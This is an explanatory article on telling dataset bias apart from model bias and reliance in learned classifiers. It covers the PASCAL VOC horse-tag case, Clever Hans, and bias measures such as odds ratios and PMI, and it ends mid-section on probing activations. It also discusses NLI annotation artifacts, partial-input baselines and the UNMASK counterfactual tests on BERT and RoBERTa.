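# Dataset Bias and Model Bias in Learned Classifiers: Telling Them Apart and Removing Learned Shortcuts

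## How a classifier learns, and three things called bias

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers usually collect examples labeled with the right answers and use a training procedure to adjust the program until its answers match, rather than writing its rules by hand. The examples can contain patterns unrelated to the task, and a classifier that relies on one of them may fail when that pattern is absent. Researchers call this problem "dataset bias" or "model bias", often without distinguishing the two.

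The horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007 show why the difference matters. Researchers used this collection of 9,963 images for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carried a source tag, a small copyright mark at the bottom of the image, which the benchmark's creators had not noticed. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues first reported the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), and Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues ran further tests on it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

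Both papers compare two classifiers. The older design, a Fisher vector classifier, computes descriptions of many small patches of the image, condenses them into one long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of that list. The other is a deep neural network, which passes the image through a stack of layers whose settings come from training. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network. Average precision reaches 100% when a model ranks every picture with a horse above every picture without one. But attribution maps, which score each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output, highlighted the horse and rider for the network and the corner with the tag for the Fisher vector model.

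Editing the photographs confirmed this. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" dropped so far that it no longer detected the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The model must also have used other cues, since four-fifths of the horse pictures lacked the tag. Many of those came from show-jumping tournaments, and in them the model relied on hurdles and other surroundings.

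The comparison is imperfect because the two models learned from different sets of pictures. The Fisher vector model trained on the 2007 edition of the collection. The network first trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection, and the researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the 2012 edition. The comparison therefore shows that two models with nearly equal test scores can rely on different evidence, but not whether the training pictures or the learning procedure made the difference.

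The title of the 2019 paper refers to another horse, Clever Hans, who belonged to a Mr. von Osten. In the early 1900s, Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and seemed able to read, count and calculate. Beran (2012) recalls in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that some of the foremost experts on animal behaviour at first vouched for him. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that ended this belief. He had the horse tap out numbers printed on cards. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests; when nobody present could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49 tests. With large blinders on, he answered correctly 89% of the time if he could still see the questioner and 6% of the time if he could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it once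 the taps had reached the right number. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name "Clever Hans" for models that succeed through a cue of this kind.

### From examples to a trained model

Each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer treated as correct, such as "horse". A feature is any property of the input that a model can compute, such as the outline of a neck, the colour of the lower half of the picture, or lettering in a corner. The core feature is the property the task is about, here the animal. A cue is any other property that is correlated with the label in the data, such as the source tag.

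A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training consists of setting them. For that it needs a loss, a number expressing how far the model's answer to one example lies from the label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What an engineer wants is a low average loss over all the inputs the model will ever meet, a quantity that Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, calls the risk. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows the full distribution of inputs and labels. The practical substitute is the average over the n training examples at hand:

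E(w) = (1/n) × [ L(y₁, f(x₁, w)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ, w)) ]

Here w is the model's parameters, f(x₁, w) is the model's output for the first input, y₁ is that input's label, and L is the loss. The usual way to train a classifier is to choose the w that minimizes E(w), which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

The formula compares answers with labels and has no term for why the model gave an answer. A horse picture that the model gets right because of the tag therefore lowers the average as much as one it gets right because of the horse. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly notes that a model trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds is given images and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

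A low training loss can also mean that the model has memorized its examples. Engineers therefore divide their data into splits. They use the training split to set the parameters and the validation split to make choices about training, such as which of several candidate models to keep. *Inductive Bias*, a set of course slides from Brigham Young University, describes a common procedure: engineers stop training where accuracy on the validation split flattens, then use a separate test split to predict future accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that this prediction assumes training and test examples come from the same distribution. Practitioners secure this by dividing one collection at random.

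Random division guards well against memorizing but not against reliance on the tag, because the tag appears on roughly the same share of horse pictures in every split. A model that depends on the tag therefore scores as well in the test as it did in training. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of the problem. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network easily sorted new images with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing once position no longer went with shape. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could have passed the first test, so only images that break the usual pattern can show which rule the network learned.

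Hans had passed the same sort of test many times. Pfungst reports that the horse responded more or less readily to forty people, so changing the questioner was not enough to expose him. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer. Beran concludes that in animal research, someone who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response.

Machine learning practice often falls short of the equivalent rule. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that validation and test splits often contain the same misleading association as the training data, so overall accuracy overstates how well a model will do elsewhere. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work on chest X-rays in which some models classified COVID-19 just as well after the researchers had covered the lungs. The problem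 also affects newer designs. *Chimera* (2025) tested open-source vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question, and found that they exploited surface patterns in the wording when the picture was missing, though larger models did so somewhat less.

### Three meanings of one word

"Bias" can describe the data, the learning procedure or the finished model.

Dataset bias is a statistical association between a cue and the label that the task does not justify. It exists before any training, and a statistic such as the odds ratio can express its strength without a model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates associations that arise in the world from those that arise in sampling. The association between waterbirds and water is of the first kind, because waterbirds spend more time near water. A photographer's mark that appears on only one kind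 of bird, like the tag on the horses, is an accident of how someone gathered the pictures. In both cases, whether the association is misleading depends on the task. For a classifier meant to identify habitats, the water would be the core feature and the bird the cue.

The second sense of bias describes the learning procedure. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias, as Gordon and desJardins quote him, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. This is now called inductive bias, and it covers the preferences that an architecture, a loss or an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) brings when several solutions fit the data equally well. A learning procedure needs such preferences because many rules agree on the training examples but disagree about everything else, and without a preference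 it could not pick an answer for a new input. But the preference can favour the wrong rule. The network that sorted stars and moons by position was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues remark that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, would have prevented it from learning this rule, even from the same training images.

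Reliance, the third sense of bias, is a property of the trained model. It is how much the model's output changes when only the cue changes. Cutting out the source tag tests this directly. The Fisher vector model showed heavy reliance on the tag, while the network showed almost none. A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on even though the task does not warrant it. The Fisher vector model also had a shortcut for boats, which it detected mainly by the water beneath them. It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the network still used the wreck's outline as evidence for a boat.

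"Model bias" can mean either inductive bias or reliance, and arguments go wrong when a writer switches between these meanings. Demonstrating reliance shows what a particular model does with a cue. It doesn't show how strong the association was in the data, or whether another procedure would have learned the same thing from it.

The most familiar meaning of "bias" in public debate is social unfairness, a harm to people. A shortcut can cause it when the cue is a trait such as sex or stands in for one. For example, Geirhos and colleagues mention a system that predicted hiring decisions from résumés and favoured men. Unfairness can also have other causes, such as labels that record unjust decisions. Many shortcuts, such as the copyright tag, disadvantage no social group.

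### One thousand images and two models

An invented example shows how much the bias in a dataset can differ from the bias in a model. The dataset contains 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. The label is the kind of bird, the core feature is the bird's body, and the cue is the background. All but ten of the waterbirds appear over water, and all but ten of the landbirds appear over land.

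A group consists of all examples that share both a label and a value of the cue, which gives four groups here. The two groups of ten are minority groups because the background in them points to the wrong label. Suppose one model uses only the background, another uses only the bird's body, and each identifies that property without error.

| | Images | Model using only the cue | Model using only the core feature |
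|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | 490 | 100% | 100% |
| Waterbirds over land | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Landbirds over water | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Landbirds over land | 490 | 100% | 100% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 1,000 | 98% | 100% |
| **Average group accuracy** | | 50% | 100% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 100% |

Overall accuracy counts every image equally, so the cue-only model scores 98%, with 980 of 1,000 images right. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies, weighted equally regardless of size, and the same model scores 50%, no better than random guessing. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, which is zero for this model. Both columns use the same data, so any measure of dataset bias computed from it is the same for both, even though one model relies entirely on the background and the other doesn't use it at all.

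With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the cue-only model has an average loss of 0.02 and the core-feature model has none, so ERM favors the core-feature model. But a flexible network can also bring the training loss to zero by following the background and memorizing the 20 exceptions. The memorized exceptions don't help on 1,000 new photographs in the same proportions, and accuracy falls back to 98%. Since this solution and the one based on the bird's body both fit the training data perfectly, ERM alone doesn't favor either, and the inductive bias determines which one the network learns.

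Real birds are also harder to classify than the table implies. If the core-feature model misclassifies 3% of every group because some birds are small or half hidden, its overall accuracy is 97%. That is one point below the accuracy of the model that ignores birds altogether, so an engineer who chooses by overall accuracy will pick the shortcut model. Choosing by worst-group accuracy would reverse the decision, because the core-feature model scores about 97% on its worst group and the shortcut model scores zero.

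It is a noisy measure, though, when the groups are this small. With ten images in a minority group, a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points, and Delzer and Bender found that having too few minority examples in the validation split made model selection unreliable.

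## Bias in a dataset and how it is measured

Half of the invented bird photographs show waterbirds, but 98% of those with water in the background do. Dataset bias starts with this kind of association between the label, y, and an attribute of the input, a, which here is the background. The two are associated when P(y | a), the probability of the label among examples with that attribute, differs from P(y), its probability across the whole dataset. The association is dataset bias if, in addition, nothing about the task justifies it.

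The formal definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* has the same two parts. It starts with a list of features relevant to the task and defines any correlation between the label and a feature outside that list as spurious, even if the correlation is perfect.

### Putting a number on the association

The odds ratio compares two sets of odds. Over water, the odds that a bird is a waterbird are 490 to 10, or 49. Over land they are 10 to 490, or 1/49. Dividing the first by the second gives

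(490 × 490) / (10 × 10) = 2,401.

A value of 1 would mean no association. The ratio stays the same if the number of waterbirds doubles and their backgrounds stay in proportion, so it suits comparisons between datasets with different mixes of labels. It becomes infinite when a minority group is empty. The invented minority groups each make up 1% of the images, which is a realistic size. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which hair colour often serves as the label and sex as the cue. Blond men make up 0.86% of its training images, according to *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (2021).

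Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often an attribute and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, y) = log [ P(a, y) / (P(a) × P(y)) ]

Waterbirds over water make up 0.49 of the pictures, where 0.25 would be expected by chance. The ratio is 1.96, and its base-2 logarithm, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is 0.97 bits. For waterbirds over land, the ratio is 0.04 and the PMI is −4.64 bits. The average PMI over all four groups, weighted by their frequency, is the mutual information of background and label, about 0.86 bits. The maximum here is 1 bit because the two labels are equally common, so the background provides most of the information needed to determine the label.

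Rare attributes distort a ranking by PMI. Suppose a photographer's mark appears on a single waterbird picture and nowhere else. Its PMI with "waterbird" is a full bit, higher than that of water. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, avoid this with a standard test statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples with the attribute, p̂ is the share of them that carry the label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. The mark has a z of 1, which is not evidence of bias, and water has a z of about 21.

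Simple thresholds can also count words as biased by chance. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) call a word biased if it occurs at least three times and at least 80% of its examples share a label. By that rule, 27% of the words in the training split of a Chinese dataset of question pairs were biased, and 41% of the examples contained one. Some of those words probably qualified by luck, since three examples all share a label one time in four when two labels are equally likely. Luck is a less likely explanation for the word for "handy", which occurred in 35 examples, 33 of them with the same label.

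### Where the skew comes from

Some of the skew comes from how people select examples. Gardner and colleagues model this with a collector who draws film reviews from an unbiased pool. If a negative review contains the word "amazing", the collector discards it with probability r and draws another. Among the collected reviews containing the word, the share of positive ones is then 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and one when r is 1. This share doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so collecting more in the same way makes the skew easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

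Measuring equipment can also bias a dataset. If most of the sick patients in a dataset come from one hospital, the appearance of that hospital's scans correlates with the diagnosis. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions models for pneumonia and dementia that depended on hospital identifiers or image quality.

Annotators, the people who write or label the examples, bring their own habits to a dataset. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs, researchers showed online workers a photo caption as the premise and had them write a hypothesis for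 each label.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) inferred how the workers saved time. For entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or a cause. For contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their example started with two dogs running through a field and gave "animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral.

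Other associations are true of the world. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a model could judge without any premise that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. They treat these associations as a separate category of dataset bias, because knowing them is part of understanding language. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, reserve "bias" for systematic error, a definition that excludes real and well-studied differences between populations. That is too narrow here because it would leave out the link between waterbirds and water.

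### Models as measuring instruments

Researchers must suspect a particular attribute before they can compute an odds ratio, but they can use a partial-input baseline if they only suspect some part of the input. They delete everything except that part from the training and test examples, train a new model on what remains, purely as a diagnostic, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common label.

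Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses, which should reveal little about whether they follow from their premises. It labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises also include fiction, letters and telephone speech, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35% for the most common label. Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most common label on six of the ten. On the semantic proto-roles dataset (SPR), it scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.

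Single words account for part of this. Poliak and colleagues count 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in contradictions, and 108 of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. In another of their datasets, grammar seems to have indicated the label. Automatic word substitution had produced many ungrammatical hypotheses, and these tended not to follow from the premise.

Replacing the workers with language models has not removed the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on data from three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share writing patterns. SNLI is still in use, and it still has its old giveaways. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural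 Language Inference* (2026) reports that the strongest signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

The other way to measure dataset bias is to train a classifier to predict which dataset an example came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tried this on twelve image collections. Their classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Part of that accuracy is harmless, since the twelve included a collection of cars and one of scenes. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) attributes most of the difference to the collections' differing goals, but adds that some of it remains when researchers isolate particular objects.

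Liu and He repeated the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with three large collections that were supposed to be more diverse. A modern network identified the correct collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33% for guessing. As a control, they drew several pretend datasets at random from a single collection. A network can memorize which images went into each pretend dataset, but nothing it learns helps it classify new images. The score on the real collections therefore reflects patterns that recur across images.

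Researchers have since applied the test to brain scans, driving scenes, licence plates and text. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) recounts this work and questions what the test captures. The question is fair, because high accuracy shows that collections differ, but the difference may be unrelated to the labels. If all the pictures in one collection were slightly darker, a network could tell which collection a picture came from, but brightness would not help it find horses. The difference becomes dataset bias when someone merges collections with different mixes of labels, such as scans of sick patients from one hospital and of healthy people from another.

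### What a partial-input baseline leaves open

A partial-input model can fail on a dataset even when it is full of patterns that give away the label. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an example by adding a code word to each sentence of the SNLI pairs. Code word A in the premise with B in the hypothesis always meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. Other code words combined in the same way, so each one occurred with all three labels. Neither sentence's code word revealed the label by itself, but a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either sentence.

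They found a milder version in the real data. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so one extra word solved 15% of the examples the first model had got wrong. One of these was the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", which the model correctly called a contradiction once it also had the word "camera", apparently because training captions that mention a camera tend to describe children smiling at it.

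A successful baseline is also easy to misread. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both the premise and the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on giveaways in the hypothesis, but the evidence doesn't fully support this, because the hard examples may be difficult for other reasons. The hypothesis-only classifier also scores zero on the hard examples by construction, so the full model's 72.7% suggests that it made substantial use of the premise.

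Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise she is riding it through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

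On 300 edited SNLI pairs, a model trained on full pairs was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. On 300 edited examples from a related task, it was right 75% and 76% of the time. So the model did use the premise, but not reliably enough to justify the title's unqualified "they don't".

The answer also varies by dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that models trained on MultiNLI often ignored the premise, while models trained on a reading-comprehension dataset with an even stronger partial-input signal used both parts of the input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies partial-input baselines to labels of failures by AI agents, concludes only that a successful baseline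 shows a cue exists.

### Which associations are spurious?

Gardner and colleagues give the strictest definition of bias. They argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry any information about the label, so P(label | word) should be the same for every label. They call such tasks competency problems. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader judges the sentence as a whole. Under this definition, any association between one word and the label is spurious. Their z test flags a great many words in SNLI, including "for" and "to" as signs of a neutral hypothesis.

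A natural objection is that "amazing" is a good reason to think a review favourable. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) develops this objection with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. The sentence is still praise if "movie" replaces "pizza", but not if "greasy" replaces "amazing". Only "pizza" is therefore spurious in the usual sense, even though the two words could have identical counts in the data.

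Eisenstein also shows that real language could rarely satisfy the strict rule. In a toy grammar where a sentence joins a plain or negated verb to a good or bad adjective, exactly half of the favourable sentences and half of the unfavourable ones must contain a negation for neither part to predict the sentiment on its own. People would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Even then, changing the adjective would reverse the sentiment, although the adjective alone predicted nothing. A feature can therefore affect the correct label without being associated with it, or the reverse.

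Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question why the rule should apply only to single words. In their example of four training sentences, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model can memorize the pairs and then misjudge "not very good". The argument for balancing single words therefore also applies to pairs, and then to longer combinations. But if no combination of words predicted the label, a model would have nothing to learn. They add that some defaults are worth learning, such as the assumption that someone who received a gift is happy unless the context suggests otherwise.

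Negation is harder to classify than pizza or praise. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. Both are low for a director's name in a film review. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient, because the rest of the sentence also matters. A model would fail at the task if it ignored "not" or if it answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared. In SNLI, negation is associated with contradiction both because of its meaning and because workers habitually used it to write contradictions, and PMI measures the two effects together.

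Part of this dispute is about what the task is. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to a system that only has to sort film reviews, but object to it when the aim is to test whether a machine understands language. Statistics computed from inputs and labels cannot be used to decide between those aims. They also cannot distinguish "pizza" from "amazing" when the counts match, because that requires knowing whether changing the word would change the correct label. Eisenstein is right that calling a correlation spurious requires knowledge of the domain.

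## Testing whether a model uses a biased cue

Three claims about a biased cue are easy to confuse: that the cue is associated with the label in the data, that the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute from an input) encode the cue, so its value can be read from them, and that the model relies on the cue, meaning its decision depends on it.

The invented bird photographs show how some of the claims can be true of a model while others are false. Let b be 1 if the bird has a waterbird's body and −1 if it has a landbird's, and let g be 1 if the background is water and −1 if it is land. Suppose four models each compute a score and turn it into a probability of "waterbird", 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

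| Model | Activations contain | Score | p("waterbird"), waterbird over water | p("waterbird"), same bird over land | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | b | b | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| B | b and g | b + 0 × g | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| C | b and g | b + 0.5 × g | 0.82 | 0.62 | −0.20 |
| D | b and g | b + 2 × g | 0.95 | 0.27 | −0.68 |

All four models learned from the same biased photographs. Model A does not encode the background, and model B encodes it but gives it no weight. Models C and D use it. Model D misclassifies every bird whose background doesn't match, while model C classifies every bird correctly because the background changes its probabilities but never its predicted class. A model has to encode a cue to use it, but it can learn from data in which the cue is associated with the label without encoding the cue, and it can encode the cue without using it.

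Even if model A does not encode the background, someone could guess the background from its activations with 98% accuracy on the 1,000 photographs, because b and g agree in 98% of them. The accuracy would fall to chance only on a set of pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations of b and g.

### Accuracy where the cue and the label conflict

The simplest way to test whether a model uses a cue is to compare its accuracy on examples where the cue points to the right label with its accuracy on examples where the cue points to the wrong one. For natural language inference, researchers often use a test set called HANS, in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer", although the two sentences contain the same words. A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will get such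 pairs wrong.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) ran this test in *UNMASK* on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from 2018 and 2019, after training both on MultiNLI. When the hypothesis followed from the premise, both models were right more than 97% of the time. When it didn't follow and only reused the premise's words, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. Among these pairs, when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, BERT was right 1.4% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. BERT was therefore answering "entailment" almost regardless of what the sentences meant, which is hard to explain unless it relied on shared words.

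Smaller gaps are more ambiguous. In one of MultiNLI's validation splits, only 87 neutral hypotheses contain a negation word. BERT labeled 62% of them correctly, versus about 85% of the whole split. Reliance on negation would explain the difference, but neutral pairs with a negation may also be harder for any reader to judge. The test can also miss a model's reliance on a cue, since Model C relies on the background and would still score 100% on every group.

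### Changing only the cue

A counterfactual edit avoids comparing easy examples with hard ones, because it compares an example with itself. The tester changes the cue, leaves the correct label as it was, and records how the model's output moves. If y is the label that the cue points to, the average effect over n edited examples is

Δ = (1/n) × [ (p(y | edited x₁) − p(y | original x₁)) + … + (p(y | edited xₙ) − p(y | original xₙ)) ]

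For model C and waterbirds over water, Δ is −0.20, so this measure detects reliance that accuracy does not show. Cutting the source tag out of the horse photographs was an edit of this kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists other image edits, such as changing the background, deleting or replacing the object, and mixing the objects of one category with the backgrounds of another. Unlike the other edits, deleting the object also removes the correct label, so it shows whether the background alone is enough to produce the answer.

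The main risk is that an edit changes more than the cue. A pasted background can leave a visible seam or the wrong light on the bird, and the model may react to those flaws. The problem is worse in text, because words that serve as cues usually also carry meaning. Replacing "never" with "rarely" removes a cue for contradiction, but it may also turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. A model that understood both sentences would then correctly lower its probability of "contradiction", and the tester would wrongly count the drop as reliance on the cue.

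### From candidate rules to tested cues

Conflict tests and edits both require someone to suspect a cue first. UNMASK automates that step and then applies both tests. It shows the language model GPT-4o 5,000 MultiNLI pairs in small batches, without their labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns, such as the hypothesis containing "no" or "never", and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. The same code can later be used to count examples, check edits and divide the data into groups.

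The run produced 625 candidate rules. Repairing faulty rules and merging duplicates left 172. UNMASK tests each rule against all three labels on one part of the data, correcting for the 516 comparisons. An association is kept only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and it holds up again on the 30% of examples set aside. Further filters drop rules that cover more than 90% of a label's examples or predict the label poorly. The ten highest-ranked associations that remained were then tested on the models.

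These steps establish dataset bias. To test whether a model uses a cue, UNMASK first takes the examples whose correct label differs from the one associated with the cue, and checks whether the model predicts the associated label more often when the cue is present. All ten cues passed this screening on both models. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each cue while keeping the label. Ravuru and Srivastava used the cue's rule to confirm that the cue was gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label of the new pair without seeing the old one. They counted a cue as exploited if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

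BERT met that standard for nine cues and RoBERTa for six, in each of three training runs. Six of the ten cues appear below, with BERT's average change in percentage points.

| Cue | Label it points to | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean change, BERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | used | used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | used | used |
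| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | used | used |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | used | not shown |
| Absolute words in both sentences, a negative one in only one of them | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | used | not shown |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | not shown | not shown |

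The odds ratio is evidently a poor guide to whether a model relies on a cue. Negation has the lowest ratio of the ten cues, yet both models used it, while RoBERTa showed no dependence on several cues with much higher ratios. Both models were trained on the same MultiNLI data and tested on the same edited pairs, so neither the cues' association with the labels nor the quality of the edits can explain the difference between them. The conflict comparison gave ten positive results for each model, and the edits confirmed only 15 of the 20.

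The cue with the strongest association, an odds ratio of 10.01, counts as used by neither model, but the evidence for this is thin. The cue is rare, and only 27 distinct edited pairs were available. BERT's average change of −7.4 points is well beyond the 3-point threshold and larger than the change for two cues that BERT does count as using. BERT doesn't count as using this cue because the p-value was 0.113. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had a power of 0.34, so it would miss an effect of the observed size about two times in three. They still consider the result consistent with genuine non-use.

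The overlap between the rules is another reason for doubt. A pair that matches the 10.01 rule also matches the 8.05 rule, unless its premise also contains a negative word. It would be odd for BERT to use the broader 8.05 rule and ignore the 10.01 rule, which is nearly a special case of it. It is safer to conclude that nobody has shown whether BERT uses this cue. The general point doesn't depend on it, because RoBERTa's result for the "there is" rule is based on 78 pairs and shows practically no effect.

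In one edited pair, the original premise describes the temples of Nepal and uses "all" twice. The hypothesis says that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. GPT-4o removed both uses of "all" and rewrote the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown". This removed four of the ten cues at once, so the change in BERT's output cannot be attributed to any one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this and describe Δ as an upper bound on each cue's contribution, but Δ is an upper bound only if the other cues shift the output in the same direction. The new hypothesis also still contains a negation, "cannot", which the rule's word list omits. If BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "not", the edit understates its reliance on negation.

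An edit can also make the original label less accurate. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MultiNLI edits and found that 45 strictly kept their label, while the other five narrowed or softened the original. If a tenth of the edits weaken a contradiction, and a model without any shortcut lowers its probability of contradiction by 30 points on those edits, the average falls by 3 points, which is exactly the threshold. Most of the measured changes are several times larger, so this effect alone is unlikely to explain them, but it makes the borderline verdicts less certain.

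On film reviews, the same procedure found no exploited cues. UNMASK's statistics identified ten patterns in each of two collections, SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible". Five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns had enough examples to test, and the average changes were −0.26 and −0.67 points respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this result because such words express the sentiment that the task is about. They go too far when they add that the model has learned to ignore these words. An edit that keeps a review favourable has to leave or insert other praise, which BERT can use instead, and an IMDB review averages 231 words. The result therefore shows that BERT can do without a particular word, but not that it ignores the word when it is there. It also comes from one model and one training run.

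The opposite difficulty arises in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, where both models passed the test for all ten cues. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points in one training run, and relying on those words looks like a shortcut. But the largest effect, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are a good part of what makes a comment toxic, so relying on them is hardly a shortcut.

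Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that UNMASK finds only what can be expressed as a rule. It misses shortcuts that depend on topic, style or meaning, as well as imbalances in how often each label occurs.

### Reading the activations and changing them

Some cues, such as a patient's age in an X-ray, are hard to edit, so researchers often look inside the model. They usually train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the cue from the model's activations while keeping the model's parameters fixed. If the probe does well on new inputs, the cue is decodable from the activations.

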